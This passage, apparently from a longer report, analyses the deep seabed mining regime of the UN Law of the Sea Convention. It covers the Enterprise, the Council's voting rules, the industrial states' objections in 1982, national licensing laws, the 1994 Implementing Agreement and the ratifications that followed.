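The Enterprise had to follow sound commercial principles and could not sell its metals at non-commercial discounts. The Assembly would elect the Enterprise's 15-member Governing Board, whose members could not take instructions from any government. But the Enterprise had to act within the Assembly's general policies and obey the Council's directives.

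The Enterprise would also have had large advantages over the consortium. An interest-free loan of $500 million would save it $50 million a year at 10% interest. It would pay the Authority nothing for up to ten years after it began production, which would save a mine like the consortium's another $25 million to $33 million in a good year. It would get surveyed sites without paying for the survey, a guaranteed 38,000 tonnes under the ceiling, and a right to buy technology that its competitors could not refuse to sell. The purpose stated in Annex III was to enable the Enterprise to mine effectively "at the same time as" the contractors.

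### Who made the decisions

Every member of the Authority had one vote in the Assembly, whatever its size or contribution. Decisions of substance needed two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of the members taking part in the session. The Group of 77 could meet both requirements without the vote of a single industrial state.

The Convention called the Assembly the "supreme organ" and gave it the power to set general policy, but the Council held all the specific powers to regulate mining, either alone or together with the Assembly (Oxman 1994, *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*). If the Assembly disliked the Council's proposal for sharing revenue, it could only send the proposal back.

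The Assembly elected the Council's 36 members in five groups:

| Seats | Who filled them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals, including the largest consumer and one eastern European socialist state |
| 4 | States with the largest investments in seabed mining, including one eastern European socialist state |
| 4 | Major exporters of the metals from land, at least two of them developing countries |
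| 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as landlocked, very populous or least developed countries |
| 18 | States chosen to balance the world's regions across the whole Council |

The more sensitive a question was, the more votes it needed in the Council. Directives to the Enterprise needed a two-thirds majority. Control of mining operations, the budget and the choice among applicants for production authorizations needed three-quarters. The Council needed consensus, meaning that no member formally objected, to adopt mining regulations, share out revenue, protect developing exporters from economic harm or amend Part XI.

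With all 36 members voting, ten could block a decision that required three-quarters, and thirteen could block one that required two-thirds. The consumer and investor groups had eight seats in total, at least two of them held by the Soviet bloc. That left at most six for western industrial states, which would have needed at least four allies from other groups to block a three-quarters vote. On questions that required consensus, any one member could block a decision. This protected the mining states from unwelcome regulations, but it also let a single government on the Council hold up revenue sharing, which was supposed to be the point of common heritage.

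Contractors could take some disputes to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of a new international tribunal. They could challenge the refusal of a contract, for example, or claim damages for a breach. But the Chamber could not strike down the Authority's regulations or replace the Authority's discretion with its own.

The review conference would allow states to amend the system without the usual consensus. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, states would meet to consider whether the system had worked, and would first try to agree by consensus. If they had not agreed on a system of exploration and exploitation after five years, three-quarters of the states parties could adopt amendments within the following twelve months. A year after three-quarters of the parties had ratified these amendments, they would bind every party, including those that had voted against them. If commercial mining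 had begun in 1990, the conference would have opened in 2005 and could have voted in 2010.

The conference had to preserve the common heritage principle, the ban on sovereignty claims and the rules against monopoly, and it could not affect rights under existing contracts. It is less clear whether the conference could have closed the Area to new private miners. Article 155 let it change the "system", but also required it to maintain the principles on states' participation in mining. A mining company's government would have had to join the Convention without knowing how a future majority would interpret that article.

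### Money, technology and power

Part XI redistributed money, technology and power through separate clauses, and the recipients were not always poor countries.

| Clause | What it moved | From whom | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, production charge and share of profits (Annex III, Article 13) | Money | Contractors | The Authority, and then states under a formula still to be agreed |
| Start-up loans and guarantees (Annex IV, Article 11) | Money | All states parties, in proportion to their UN dues | The Enterprise |
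| Production ceiling (Article 151) | Money, through sales and prices | Seabed miners and buyers of metal | Producers on land, in rich and poor countries alike |
| Compensation (Article 151) | Money | The Authority's funds | Developing countries that lost export earnings |
| Mandatory technology transfer (Annex III, Article 5) | Technology | Contractors and their suppliers | The Enterprise, or developing states |
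| Training programmes (Annex III, Article 15) | Technical skill | Contractors | Staff from the Authority and developing states |
| Voting rules (Articles 159 to 162) | Power | States with the money and the technology | The majority of states |
| Review conference (Article 155) | Power | Any state that opposed an amendment | Three-quarters of the parties |

Reserved areas do not fit neatly into any of these categories, because they gave the Enterprise and developing states both mineral sites and the survey data that a contractor had paid for. A site was worth little to a country without mining equipment, and the equipment was no use without capital or permission to produce. The Enterprise therefore needed reserved areas, technology transfer, start-up finance and the 38,000-tonne quota all at once to open its first mine.

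## Why did the industrial states refuse it?

The industrial states refused the seabed regime in different ways. The United States, Britain and West Germany would not sign the Convention. France, Japan and the Soviet Union signed it but held back from ratifying it. All six passed their own seabed mining laws. The United States set out its objections most fully, so most of the argument was between American officials and the Group of 77.

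### Six objectives and a failed session

The Reagan administration came into office hostile to the draft. In March 1981, a few days before a negotiating session, it announced a review and replaced much of the American delegation, and the conference made little progress for a year. On 29 January 1982 President Reagan said that most of the draft was acceptable. He would support ratification, according to the text published by the Reagan Library (1982), if the seabed part met six objectives:

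1. It must not deter the development of seabed minerals.
2. It must assure access for qualified miners, present and future, and prevent the Enterprise from monopolising the resources.
3. It must give states a say that reflects their interests and their financial contributions.
4. It must not let amendments take effect without each state's approval, which for the United States includes the Senate's.
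5. It must not set other undesirable precedents for international organisations.
6. It must be likely to win the Senate's consent, so it should contain no mandatory technology transfer and no funding for national liberation movements.

The final session opened in New York on 8 March. The American delegation presented its amendments in a document called the Green Book, which the Group of 77 took as an attack on the parallel system itself. Eleven smaller industrial states, including Canada, Australia and Sweden, drafted a compromise. According to Galindo, it failed mainly because the Americans thought it fell short of the six objectives.

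The conference made changes that included reserving a Council seat for the largest consumer of the minerals and raising the majority needed to impose amendments from two-thirds of the parties to three-quarters. It also gave "pioneer investors", the consortia already exploring the seabed, a protected claim to their sites. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, complained in Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) that the United States still refused after "all these painful concessions".

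The two sides disagreed about how much the Americans had asked for. That August, James Malone, who led the American delegation, told Congress he had not been trying to change the treaty's basic structure (quoted in Oxman). But his proposals touched nearly every part of the 1976 bargain, and the Group of 77 had said throughout 1981 that it would not accept a major overhaul.

### Compulsory sales of technology

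Both sides had argued their cases at a symposium in Berkeley in February 1982. *Perspectives on U.S. Policy Toward the Law of the Sea* (Buderi and Caron, 1985) contains the speeches. Malone and his colleague Leigh Ratiner defended the American position. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the First Committee, and Alvaro de Soto of Peru, who spoke for the Group of 77, answered them.

Malone said that inventiveness was one of America's greatest assets, and that many Americans would reject a treaty that forced private companies to sell their technology. Northcutt Ely, a Washington lawyer, testified to Congress at the request of an ocean industry association. In his statement, kept in the Reagan Library's *Law of the Sea* (1982) file, he pointed out that a company could lose the use of its own equipment if a supplier refused to share a design or the American government banned the transfer for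 security reasons. He expected Soviet allies to sit on the Enterprise's board.

Engo replied that nobody was asking for free technology. Members of Congress had told him they feared this, so the draft promised "fair and reasonable" terms. He also found the dispute odd, because people in the industry had told him that research was so expensive that companies would be eager to sell. If so, the Enterprise hardly needed the clause, and the companies had little reason to fear it. He defended the clause as insurance against a "commercial conspiracy", in which the few owners of the technology all refused to sell.

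A forced sale at a price set by arbitrators is not confiscation, because the owner is paid, but the owner still loses the right to refuse. Engo also assured contractors that they need not hand over proprietary data, but this is hard to reconcile with the final text, which covered designs, manuals and know-how.

The Group of 77 could also point to an American offer. On 1 September 1976 Henry Kissinger told delegates that technology transfer would let the advantage of certain industrial states be "equalized over a period of time", according to the Department of State Bulletin's *Secretary Kissinger Discusses U.S. Position on Law of the Sea Conference*. De Soto regarded this help as one of the conditions for letting private companies mine at all. The Americans had therefore agreed to transfer in principle, but not to the compulsory sales in later drafts. They had also not accepted Brazil's extension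 of the duty to developing states, which Galindo describes as the most contentious issue in the technology talks.

### The Enterprise as a competitor

Malone argued that the Enterprise's privileges would make independent mining uncompetitive, so sensible companies would have to form joint ventures with it or with developing countries. In some scenarios, he said, the Enterprise could end up with a monopoly. Ratiner added that American taxpayers would guarantee a quarter of the debts of a company set up to compete with American firms.

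Engo thought this fear was misplaced. The Enterprise would have the same number of sites as the other miners, who would have far more money and experience. The industrial states would also be members of the Authority that owned the Enterprise. In 1976, Kissinger had accepted that developing countries could reasonably want assurance that the Enterprise would not become "a paper institution", and he had offered to help finance it.

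Engo was probably right in the short run, because cheap financing for a single mine was unlikely to drive out consortia that included U.S. Steel, Lockheed and Mitsubishi. The long-run worry was better founded. De Soto said openly that the Group of 77 would have liked the Authority to have a virtual monopoly and had accepted the parallel system as a compromise. Ely expected the review conference to restore the original plan once the private miners had handed over their technology and money.

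### Limits on production

The Americans also objected that the production ceiling protected mines on land at the expense of everyone who bought metal. In testimony reprinted in *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention*, Malone said that his government had a "consumer-oriented philosophy" and that the draft had a protectionist bias.

Security was another reason. Ely said that eight mines in five countries supplied 90% of American manganese, which steelmakers need. He recalled that cobalt had risen from under $5 a pound to $50 or more after an invasion of Zaire from Angola. Ratiner expected South Africa and the Soviet Union to hold most of the world's manganese ore by the end of the century. He did not want American access to an alternative source to depend on an organisation in which rival producers had more influence than the United States.

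Engo answered that mining for the benefit of mankind could not mean ruining countries that depended on exports of the same metals. The 1970 declaration had called for minimising such harm. Ratiner objected that this wording appeared only in the preamble and that the United States had never accepted it as a guide for the treaty. De Soto dismissed the fear of a minerals cartel. "It just can't be done", he said, having spent several years trying to organise one for copper.

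De Soto's answer dealt with cartels, but the ceiling would have restricted supply even without a cartel. Its cost to consumers is less clear, since the ceiling would have mattered only if seabed mines could compete with mines on land.

### Votes and amendments

Ely complained that 226 million Americans would have the same vote in the Assembly as 26,000 Liechtensteiners. The Council reserved three of its 36 seats for the Soviet bloc and, until the spring of 1982, none for the United States. The United States paid a quarter of the UN budget and, by Ratiner's figures, used about a quarter of the world's raw materials. Ely doubted that the new Council seat for the largest consumer would help, because the treaty did not say how to add up the consumption of different metals, and the Soviet Union used the most manganese.

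Engo answered that state contributions were meant to last only until the Authority could support itself, so he saw no reason to give contributors permanent influence. He had also asked the states that expected to fill the Council's special-interest seats to draft the criteria themselves. And because revenue sharing already required consensus, he argued, a single Council member could block payments to a liberation movement.

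Malone wanted more than the power to block decisions. He also asked for "affirmative influence", meaning that a state should be able to get the decisions it needed on the questions most important to it. De Soto took this to mean that the United States would impose any rule it liked and block any rule it disliked.

The dispute over amendments was harder to settle, because any voting rule would have left one side exposed to a real risk. Three-quarters of the parties could change the mining system for everyone, and the Senate could not approve the Convention without that clause, because the Convention did not allow such a reservation. A state could withdraw, but Malone considered this no remedy for a country whose companies had already sunk their capital in a mine. Engo replied that if amendments needed consensus, the mining states could keep a supposedly temporary system for ever by refusing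 to agree.

### What the 1970 declaration had settled

These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about whether states were free to mine without a treaty. De Soto held that the 1970 declaration had already defined common heritage. Its principles included joint management and a ban on appropriation by any one state, and they covered every mineral in the area. He therefore rejected Malone's demand that companies be free to mine anything other than nodules until the Authority wrote rules for it.

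Ratiner said that the United States had voted for the declaration only to start negotiations, on the understanding that a treaty would supply the definition. He thought accepting the declaration had been a "tragic mistake" if other states were going to treat it as the definition. The delegates of 1970 had left this point open in order to agree, and twelve years later each side could still read the text as supporting its own position.

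### Licensing without the treaty

Unilateral American action was the alternative to the treaty even before the Reagan administration. Kissinger warned in 1976 that a complete deadlock would make it more likely, and President Carter signed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* in June 1980.

The Act treated mining as a freedom of the high seas. It disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and ownership of it, but let the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license companies to explore and later to mine. It was explicitly an interim measure. Commercial mining under a permit could not begin before 1 January 1988, and once the United States joined a treaty, new licences would have to be consistent with it. Miners normally had to process the minerals in the United States.

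The Act also provided for some sharing, through a levy on miners that would build up a fund. The fund would go to the international community under a future treaty. The levy was about 0.75% of the value of the metals. Under the Convention, a contractor choosing the simple charge would at first have paid 5%.

An American licence excluded only other Americans and citizens of "reciprocating states" from a site. These were countries with compatible mining laws whose licences the United States recognised in return. The Act did not stop a company from anywhere else from working the same site, so the licences were worth more if other mining countries joined the arrangement.

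West Germany passed its own law in 1980, and Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan followed within two years. A French commentator quoted by Galindo said his country had been "provoked by competing legislation" into a policy it had not really chosen. In September 1982 the United States, Britain, West Germany and France agreed on ways to cooperate over conflicting claims. In 1984 they made a second agreement with Japan, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, in which each country promised not to license a site that another had already authorised.

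| | Vote in April 1982 | Signed the Convention? | Own mining law | Agreements with other licensing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | No | 1980 | 1982 and 1984 |
| West Germany | Abstained | No | 1980 | 1982 and 1984 |
| Britain | Abstained | No | 1981 | 1982 and 1984 |
| France | For | Yes | 1981 | 1982 and 1984 |
| Japan | For | Yes | 1982 | 1984 |
| Soviet Union | Abstained | Yes | 1982 | None |

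France and Japan kept both routes open. They had national licences and American recognition, and as signatories they could also register sites with the commission preparing for the Authority. In 1987 the commission registered sites for France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had abstained in 1982 but did not oppose the basic design of Part XI.

Other western European states signed while stating their objections. The European Community did so in December 1984, two days before the deadline, declaring that several of its members saw "deficiencies and flaws" in Part XI. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) reprints the declaration. By mid-1994 the Convention had 61 ratifications, and the Commission counted only three, those of Iceland, Yugoslavia and Malta, from outside the developing world. Ratiner was wrong to predict that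 US allies would not sign if the United States stayed out, but largely right that they would not ratify.

The mining companies were divided. The head of one consortium, Ocean Mining Associates, told Multinational Monitor that the American vote was right. An unnamed official at another said of the protection for pioneer investors, "That's not to be sneezed at." He doubted that any board or bank would put money into a mine without secure title in international law, and de Soto had made the same point in Berkeley. But Ely compared pioneer status to "a priority in line for the guillotine", and thought that companies could not finance a mine under the treaty either.

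### The economics collapse

Who was right about the banks mattered little, because the business case for mining was disappearing. In 1968 Arvid Pardo thought most of the ocean floor might be exploitable within five years. In 1976 Kissinger said mining was about ten years away, and in 1994 the European Commission put it at least fifteen years away.

Falling metal prices were a large part of the reason. The French and Japanese consortium imagined in the previous section would have produced 40,000 tonnes of nickel, 31,000 tonnes of copper and 4,900 tonnes of cobalt a year. In 1980 nickel sold for about $3 a pound, copper for $1 and cobalt for $25, so a year's output would have been worth roughly $600 million. At 1986 prices of about $1.75, $0.65 and $7.50, the figure was about $280 million. Cobalt accounted for most of the fall, and several nodule mines opening together would have pushed its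 price down further. Nickel rose above $6 a pound in 1988 but soon fell again, and no consortium built a mine.

Costs were also high. By 1982 Ely spoke of a billion dollars per project, when borrowing and fuel were both expensive. Announcing on 9 July 1982 that the United States would not sign, Reagan conceded that "[w]orld demand and markets currently do not justify commercial development" (Reagan Library, 1982).

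In the 1980s, the refusal prevented very little mining. American companies gave up internationally recognised title to sites they could not have mined at a profit, and there was no revenue for developing countries to share. States that stayed out would also avoid financing the Enterprise once the Convention took effect. The United States mainly lost influence over the detailed rules, because it took no part in the preparatory commission that drafted them, while the Group of 77 mainly lost the capital and technology the Enterprise needed to start.

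The 1980s are a poor test of whether a group of countries can enforce common heritage against a holdout, meaning a state that stays outside a regime that needs it. No American company tried to mine commercially in defiance of the Convention, and no bank had to decide whether an American licence was good enough to lend against.

### Money, control and precedent

The Europeans' complaints were largely about money. When the UN Secretary-General began talks in 1990 to rescue the Convention, the participants identified eight obstacles to ratification. Four were financial: the costs to member states, the production limits, the compensation fund and the payments due from contractors. A fifth, the Enterprise, was partly financial because members had to fund it. Two more, the Authority's voting rules and the review conference, concerned control, and the last was technology transfer.

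Reagan's list omits both the contractors' payments and the loans to the Enterprise, though Malone did complain about the financial burden. Access, voting and amendments were questions of control. The production ceiling was partly about the price of metals, but the Americans also opposed it on principle, as they did compulsory technology transfer.

Better terms could have met many of the financial objections, and different voting rules could have met those about control, but the objection about precedent was harder to bargain over. Malone told Congress that even a solution that worked for the seabed might be unacceptable if it set a bad model for a later negotiation. Ratiner had already lobbied against the United States signing a treaty that would have made the Moon's resources common heritage. Koh attributed the refusal to ideological conservatives defeating pragmatic ones. He was hardly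 neutral, but the timing supports him. By Reagan's own account, nobody could yet say when seabed mining would become profitable, so the prospect of early profits cannot have been the main reason for refusing.

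## What did the 1994 Agreement remove, and what did it keep?

The 1994 Agreement removed most of the clauses in Part XI that would have moved technology, start-up money and voting power to developing states. It kept the declaration that the Area is common heritage, the ban on appropriating it, and the Authority that licenses miners. The industrial states got nearly everything the United States had sought unsuccessfully in 1982, and no country voted against the Agreement.

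### Four years of informal talks

Developing states had begun to shift their position several years earlier. Chile appealed for changes to Part XI in 1986, and in 1987 the Group of 77 offered to talk to any interested country, whether or not it had signed the Convention. Chile's delegate recalled both steps in the debate printed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 101st Meeting* (1994).

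By 1990 the Convention was approaching 60 ratifications, nearly all from developing countries, and it would enter into force a year after the sixtieth. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped, and the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), a collection of papers from the talks, describes growing acceptance in the Group of 77 that mining was a much poorer prospect than it had seemed in the 1970s.

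On 19 July 1990 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, brought together about 30 states, including Britain, Germany and an initially sceptical United States. He told them that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century, and that international relations and economic thinking had changed since 1982. By October the participants had listed the eight obstacles described earlier and environmental concerns.

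The talks took fifteen rounds, and from 1992 any delegation could attend. Nobody kept official records, so governments could try out ideas without committing themselves. In August 1993 diplomats from eleven countries, including Jamaica, Nigeria, Germany and the United States, circulated an anonymous draft known as the Boat Paper, which soon became the working text.

Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, which meant Part XI would take effect a year later in its original form unless states agreed on an alternative. That would leave the existing parties running an Authority with hardly any rich members, and the industrial states with no say in its rules. Negotiators left the two hardest questions, voting in the Council and the future of the Enterprise, until the final rounds.

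On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none. The United States voted in favour. Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela abstained. Russia complained that the text did too little to control the Authority's costs and treated early investors unequally.

### An agreement that overrides a treaty

The negotiators considered openly amending the Convention through a protocol, and also an interim regime that would have left the final rules to a later conference. They settled on a separate agreement "relating to the implementation" of Part XI. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994), states must read the Agreement and Part XI as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. In several places it provides that a specific article of the Convention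 "shall not apply". The printed Convention still contains those articles, so anyone who reads only the 1982 text will find provisions on mandatory technology transfer that no longer apply.

Delegates disagreed about how to describe the Agreement. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting* (1994), Brazil's delegate insisted that it was not a formal amendment and that the word "implementation" had been chosen deliberately. The British delegate accepted that the Agreement left the wording of Part XI alone, but said that the new provisions superseded the old ones in effect. Poland's delegate said that it modified some provisions "very seriously". Britain and Poland described the substance better, but Brazil's version let governments that had already ratified say that they had not reopened the 1982 package.

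The Agreement also had to bring old and new parties under the same rules. Any state that ratified the Convention after the vote automatically accepted the Agreement, and no state could join the Agreement without joining the Convention. A state that had ratified earlier could sign under a simplified procedure, which bound it after twelve months unless it objected. For the Agreement to enter into force, 40 states had to accept it, including at least seven of those covered by a 1982 resolution on early investors, and five of the seven had to be developed countries.

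From 16 November 1994 until then, every state that had voted for the Agreement would apply it provisionally unless the state opted out, even if its parliament had not yet approved it. Such a state could join the Authority as a provisional member, vote there and sponsor a miner, as long as it paid its share of the budget. These arrangements had to end by 16 November 1998. If a sponsor's provisional membership ended and it had not joined the Convention, its miner's exploration contract would end too. The United States could therefore take part for up to four years without the Senate's consent.

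### What states removed

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise, or in some cases to developing states, on request | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and miners and their sponsors cooperate if that fails |
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling, but trade rules against subsidies |
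| The Enterprise's first mine | States lend half the cost and guarantee the other half | States owe nothing |
| The Enterprise's start | It mines alongside the contractors from the beginning | It begins through joint ventures |
| Exporters harmed by seabed mining | Compensation or other help, with no limit on who might have to pay | An assistance fund, paid for by miners and voluntary gifts |
| Review conference | Three-quarters of the parties can change the system for everyone | No such conference, and amendments need consensus in the Council |
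| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for either exploration or mining |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | An amount set by the Council, from the start of production |
| Charges on production and profit | Detailed rates in the treaty | Rates to be set later, in line with those for mining on land |

In the earlier example, a Norwegian firm designed a pump for the French and Japanese consortium. Under the 1994 Agreement, the firm no longer has to promise to supply the Enterprise before the consortium can use the pump. If the Enterprise cannot find a suitable pump on the market, the Authority may ask the consortium, France and Japan to help it get one on fair commercial terms, "consistent with the effective protection of intellectual property rights". States must cooperate "fully and effectively" and ensure that their contractors do too. But the Agreement's section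 on technology does not oblige anyone to sell or set a penalty for refusing.

The consortium also no longer needs a production authorization. It gives the Authority a schedule with an estimate of its maximum output, which is not a quota. The Agreement replaced the production ceiling with the subsidy rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty of the time. A contractor that accepts a forbidden subsidy breaks a fundamental term of its contract. These rules protect mines on land from subsidised competitors, but they don't limit the market share of a seabed mine that produces at lower cost without forbidden subsidies.

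Industrial states had worried about compensation because nobody could say how much it would cost. According to a March 1991 background paper reprinted by the International Seabed Authority, compensating a country for the closure of one land mine could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The new assistance fund can draw only on voluntary gifts and whatever miners pay beyond the Authority's administrative costs.

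The Enterprise lost the most. It had needed four kinds of help to open its first mine, and the Agreement kept only the reserved areas. The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions, which for now are mainly studying markets, data and possible partners. The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when another miner gets approval to begin mining, or when someone proposes a joint venture with the Enterprise. If the venture is commercially sound, the Council must let the Enterprise operate separately, under the same obligations as any contractor.

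Even the Enterprise's claim to the reserved areas became weaker. The contractor that gave up an area has the right of first refusal on any joint venture there. If the Enterprise hasn't applied for the area within 15 years of its reservation or of the Enterprise becoming independent, whichever is later, the contractor can apply for it, provided it offers in good faith to take the Enterprise as a partner. The Enterprise could still mine with a partner that had ships and capital, but it would have little to offer that partner except a surveyed site.

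The Agreement cut the fees miners pay before production. A consortium that explored for 15 years before mining would have paid up to $15.5 million under the 1982 terms, but pays $250,000 under the Agreement. Japan's delegate particularly welcomed the end of the annual fee during exploration. For payments after production begins, the Agreement sets only principles. The system should be simple, perhaps a royalty, and a contractor can refuse to have new rates applied to an existing contract. The Agreement therefore left undecided, 27 years after Pardo's speech, how much money common heritage would bring in.

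Oxman concludes that states could no longer adopt amendments to the mining regime without American consent. That holds once the United States is on the Council, where any single member can prevent consensus, but a party without a Council seat has no such veto.

### Who can block a decision

The Council still has 36 members. The Agreement guarantees a seat, if it wants one, to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, which was the United States. Because the date is fixed, a country that later overtakes the United States does not gain the seat. The largest economy in eastern Europe has a similar guarantee.

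The Agreement divides the Council into four chambers for voting. The four large consumers of the metals form one chamber, the four large investors in seabed mining another, and the four large exporters a third. The developing states among the other 24 members form the fourth. Where the Convention does not require consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three states in a four-member chamber can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support, whereas under the 1982 voting majorities, blocking one would have taken at least ten states.

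Oxman expected the main industrial states to control the consumer and investor chambers. Developing states also got a veto, but only after an argument about whether groups made up mainly of developing states should count as chambers. Namibia had wanted every category of member to have its own protection.

The Assembly kept its rule of one vote for each state but lost much of its independence. It now sets general policy together with the Council. On budgets and any other matter within the Council's powers, it can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.

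Financial decisions also have to go through a new Finance Committee of 15 members, which decides substantive questions by consensus. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget each have a seat until the Authority can cover its own expenses. That time limit partly meets Paul Engo's 1982 objection to giving contributors permanent influence. But the committee also advises on the rules for sharing mining revenue, and because it needs consensus, any one of the five can hold up that advice for now.

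Applications for contracts follow a different rule that favours approval. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan by a simple majority, the Council normally has 60 days to reject it. If the Council does not decide in that time, the plan is approved. Rejection takes two-thirds of the Council's votes and a majority in every chamber. Oxman says three industrial states in a four-member chamber are enough to save an application. Under the rule's wording, two would be enough if all four voted, because the two votes for rejection would not be a majority.

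The Agreement changed the Council's power to reject a recommended plan less than one might expect from the industrial states' complaints. Under the Convention, the Council could reject such a plan only by consensus, which was even harder than under the Agreement. Miners gained more from two other changes. The Agreement let the Commission decide by simple majority, where the Convention had left the voting rule open, and it removed the need for a second permission to produce.

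### Earlier investors and the two-year rule

By 1993, six investors had registered sites with the preparatory commission and were acting together in the talks. France, Japan, India, Russia and China each had one, and the sixth was Interoceanmetal, a mainly eastern European group. The Agreement gave registered investors 36 months from the Convention's entry into force to request exploration contracts, and provided that their plans "shall be considered to be approved".

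The American-led consortia had licences under national laws and had stayed outside the international system for a decade without registering. They could now enter it if their sponsoring state joined, at least provisionally, and certified that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, with at least a tenth of it on the site they wanted. Their terms had to be no less favourable than those of the registered investors. Russia objected that this arrangement favoured the Americans, and had tried without success to add a guarantee of equal treatment over the $1 million annual fee.

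The Agreement also addresses deadlock over the mining regulations. The Council adopts these by consensus, so a single government could otherwise have blocked mining indefinitely. A state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations, and the Council must do so within two years. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan, relying on the Convention, the Agreement's own principles and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

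Oxman interprets the deadline, which applies to every mineral in the Area, as a response to a 1982 American complaint that minerals other than nodules would be off limits to miners until the Authority wrote rules for them. The drafters did not explain whether the Council may reject an application after it "considers" it, or how strict the environmental conditions should be if the regulations are unfinished, although each applicant must submit an assessment of the likely effects. Delegates had little reason to press these points in 1994, when they expected no mining for at least 15 years.

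### What survived

The Agreement's preamble reaffirms that the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The 1982 articles against sovereignty claims and appropriation remain in force, and any future amendment must preserve them. A miner still needs a sponsoring state and a contract from the Authority, and must give up a reserved area, train people from developing countries and pay for what it extracts. The Agreement also kept the principle of sharing revenue fairly, with particular regard to developing states, though without a formula.

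States kept the rules about who owns the seabed and who controls access to it, but removed most of the help poorer countries would have had in becoming miners themselves. Delegates judged the Agreement by which of these they thought essential. In the United Nations debate, Malaysia's delegate said the compromise had not eroded the concept of common heritage, and Malta's was pleased to see the concept reaffirmed. Iran's delegate regarded a fully working Enterprise as the main way of putting the principle into effect, and could "hardly conceive" of the new version ever competing with other miners.

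States still disagreed even about what the principle meant on the day of the vote. Russia's delegate said that seabed minerals were open to all states equally and that no group of states could control what others did there. Indonesia's delegate, Hasjim Djalal, replied for members of the Group of 77 that mining could take place only under the Convention and the Agreement.

### Why developing states accepted

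The Group of 77 formally endorsed the Agreement, and several members gave their reasons. Kenya's delegate said in the United Nations debate that it was "not easy" for states such as Kenya to reopen a package they had already ratified. But fewer than a third of the signatories had ratified the Convention, only one of them a developed industrial country, and mining was no longer expected before the next century. Argentina's delegate feared that a Convention ratified by only part of the world would be too fragile to keep order at sea. Jamaica's delegate, whose country was about to host the Authority, said that a treaty designed for all mankind needed all of mankind to join. Cuba, which mined some of the same metals on land, disliked losing the protection of the 1982 text but voted in favour so that the Authority could begin work.

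The General Assembly's resolution cites "a growing reliance on market principles". This reliance explains much of the Agreement's content, such as the trade rules and the repeated demand for "sound commercial principles", but less of its timing. American demands had hardly changed since 1982, as Oxman shows by matching them one by one to the new clauses, so it was mainly the other side that changed its position. Chile and the Group of 77 had signalled that they were willing to negotiate in 1986 and 1987, before the Cold War ended.

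The falling value of the minerals fits the dates better. Japan's delegate reported that the preparatory commission's experts expected no commercial mining before 2010. Developing states were giving up a share of profits that might be a generation away, and competition for producers on land had become just as remote. Low value cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it also gave the industrial states less reason to spend four years negotiating.

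The industrial states had other reasons to want a Convention that everyone accepted. It limited coastal states' claims and guaranteed passage through straits, both of which matter to countries with large navies and merchant fleets. Japan hoped that universal acceptance would end disputes over states that had extended their jurisdiction unilaterally. The public record contains little about navies in particular. Oxman mentions only "many other important interests in the oceans", and by 1994 states already treated much of the Convention as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined. The industrial states probably negotiated partly to make those rules secure, but there is no good evidence here that naval planners decided the terms.

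Developing countries also needed members who could pay. Without the industrial states, they would have had to fund the Authority and a new tribunal largely alone. The Enterprise's first mine would have cost far more, but according to the 1991 background paper it was unlikely to need funding for decades. The immediate saving was on offices, staff and meetings, which was little to gain for giving up so much of Part XI. It seems to have mattered more that mining was still far off, because this made the concessions easier to accept, and developing states thought the rest of the Convention was worth protecting.

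In return they got the possibility that the industrial states might join, but none was obliged to. Uruguay's delegate was reassured by the rule that no state could accept the Agreement without the Convention, but provisional application allowed an exception for up to four years. Mexico voted in favour but declined to sign until it saw better evidence that the states outside the Convention would ratify. Its delegate warned that revising Part XI was "no guarantee" that they would.

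## What has the amended regime delivered since 1994?

The 1994 Agreement brought almost every industrial state into the seabed regime except the United States, whose objections had shaped most of the Agreement's terms. By December 2026 the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force and had never authorised a mine, so there was no revenue to share. Meanwhile, an American agency was about to decide whether a company could mine the Area without the Authority's permission.

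### Who joined

Five of the six states that had refused or held back in the 1980s joined within three years of the vote. The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show that Germany joined in October 1994, France in April 1996, Japan in June 1996, Russia in March 1997 and Britain in July 1997. Italy, China and the Netherlands joined in the same period. Belgium and Poland ratified on 13 November 1998, three days before provisional membership of the Authority ended. Cambodia became the 172nd party to the Convention in February 2026, a count that includes the European Union.

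Of the 172 parties to the Convention, 155 have accepted the 1994 Agreement. The other 17 ratified the Convention before the Agreement existed. They include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, formerly Zaire, which lost the protection of the production ceiling. In practice the Authority works under the amended rules, and these 17 countries take part on the same terms as the rest.

The United States signed the Agreement the day after the vote, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in the 2003–2004 Congress and again in December 2007, but the full Senate never voted. The committee held more hearings in 2012, and that summer 34 senators announced their opposition, enough to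 block the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

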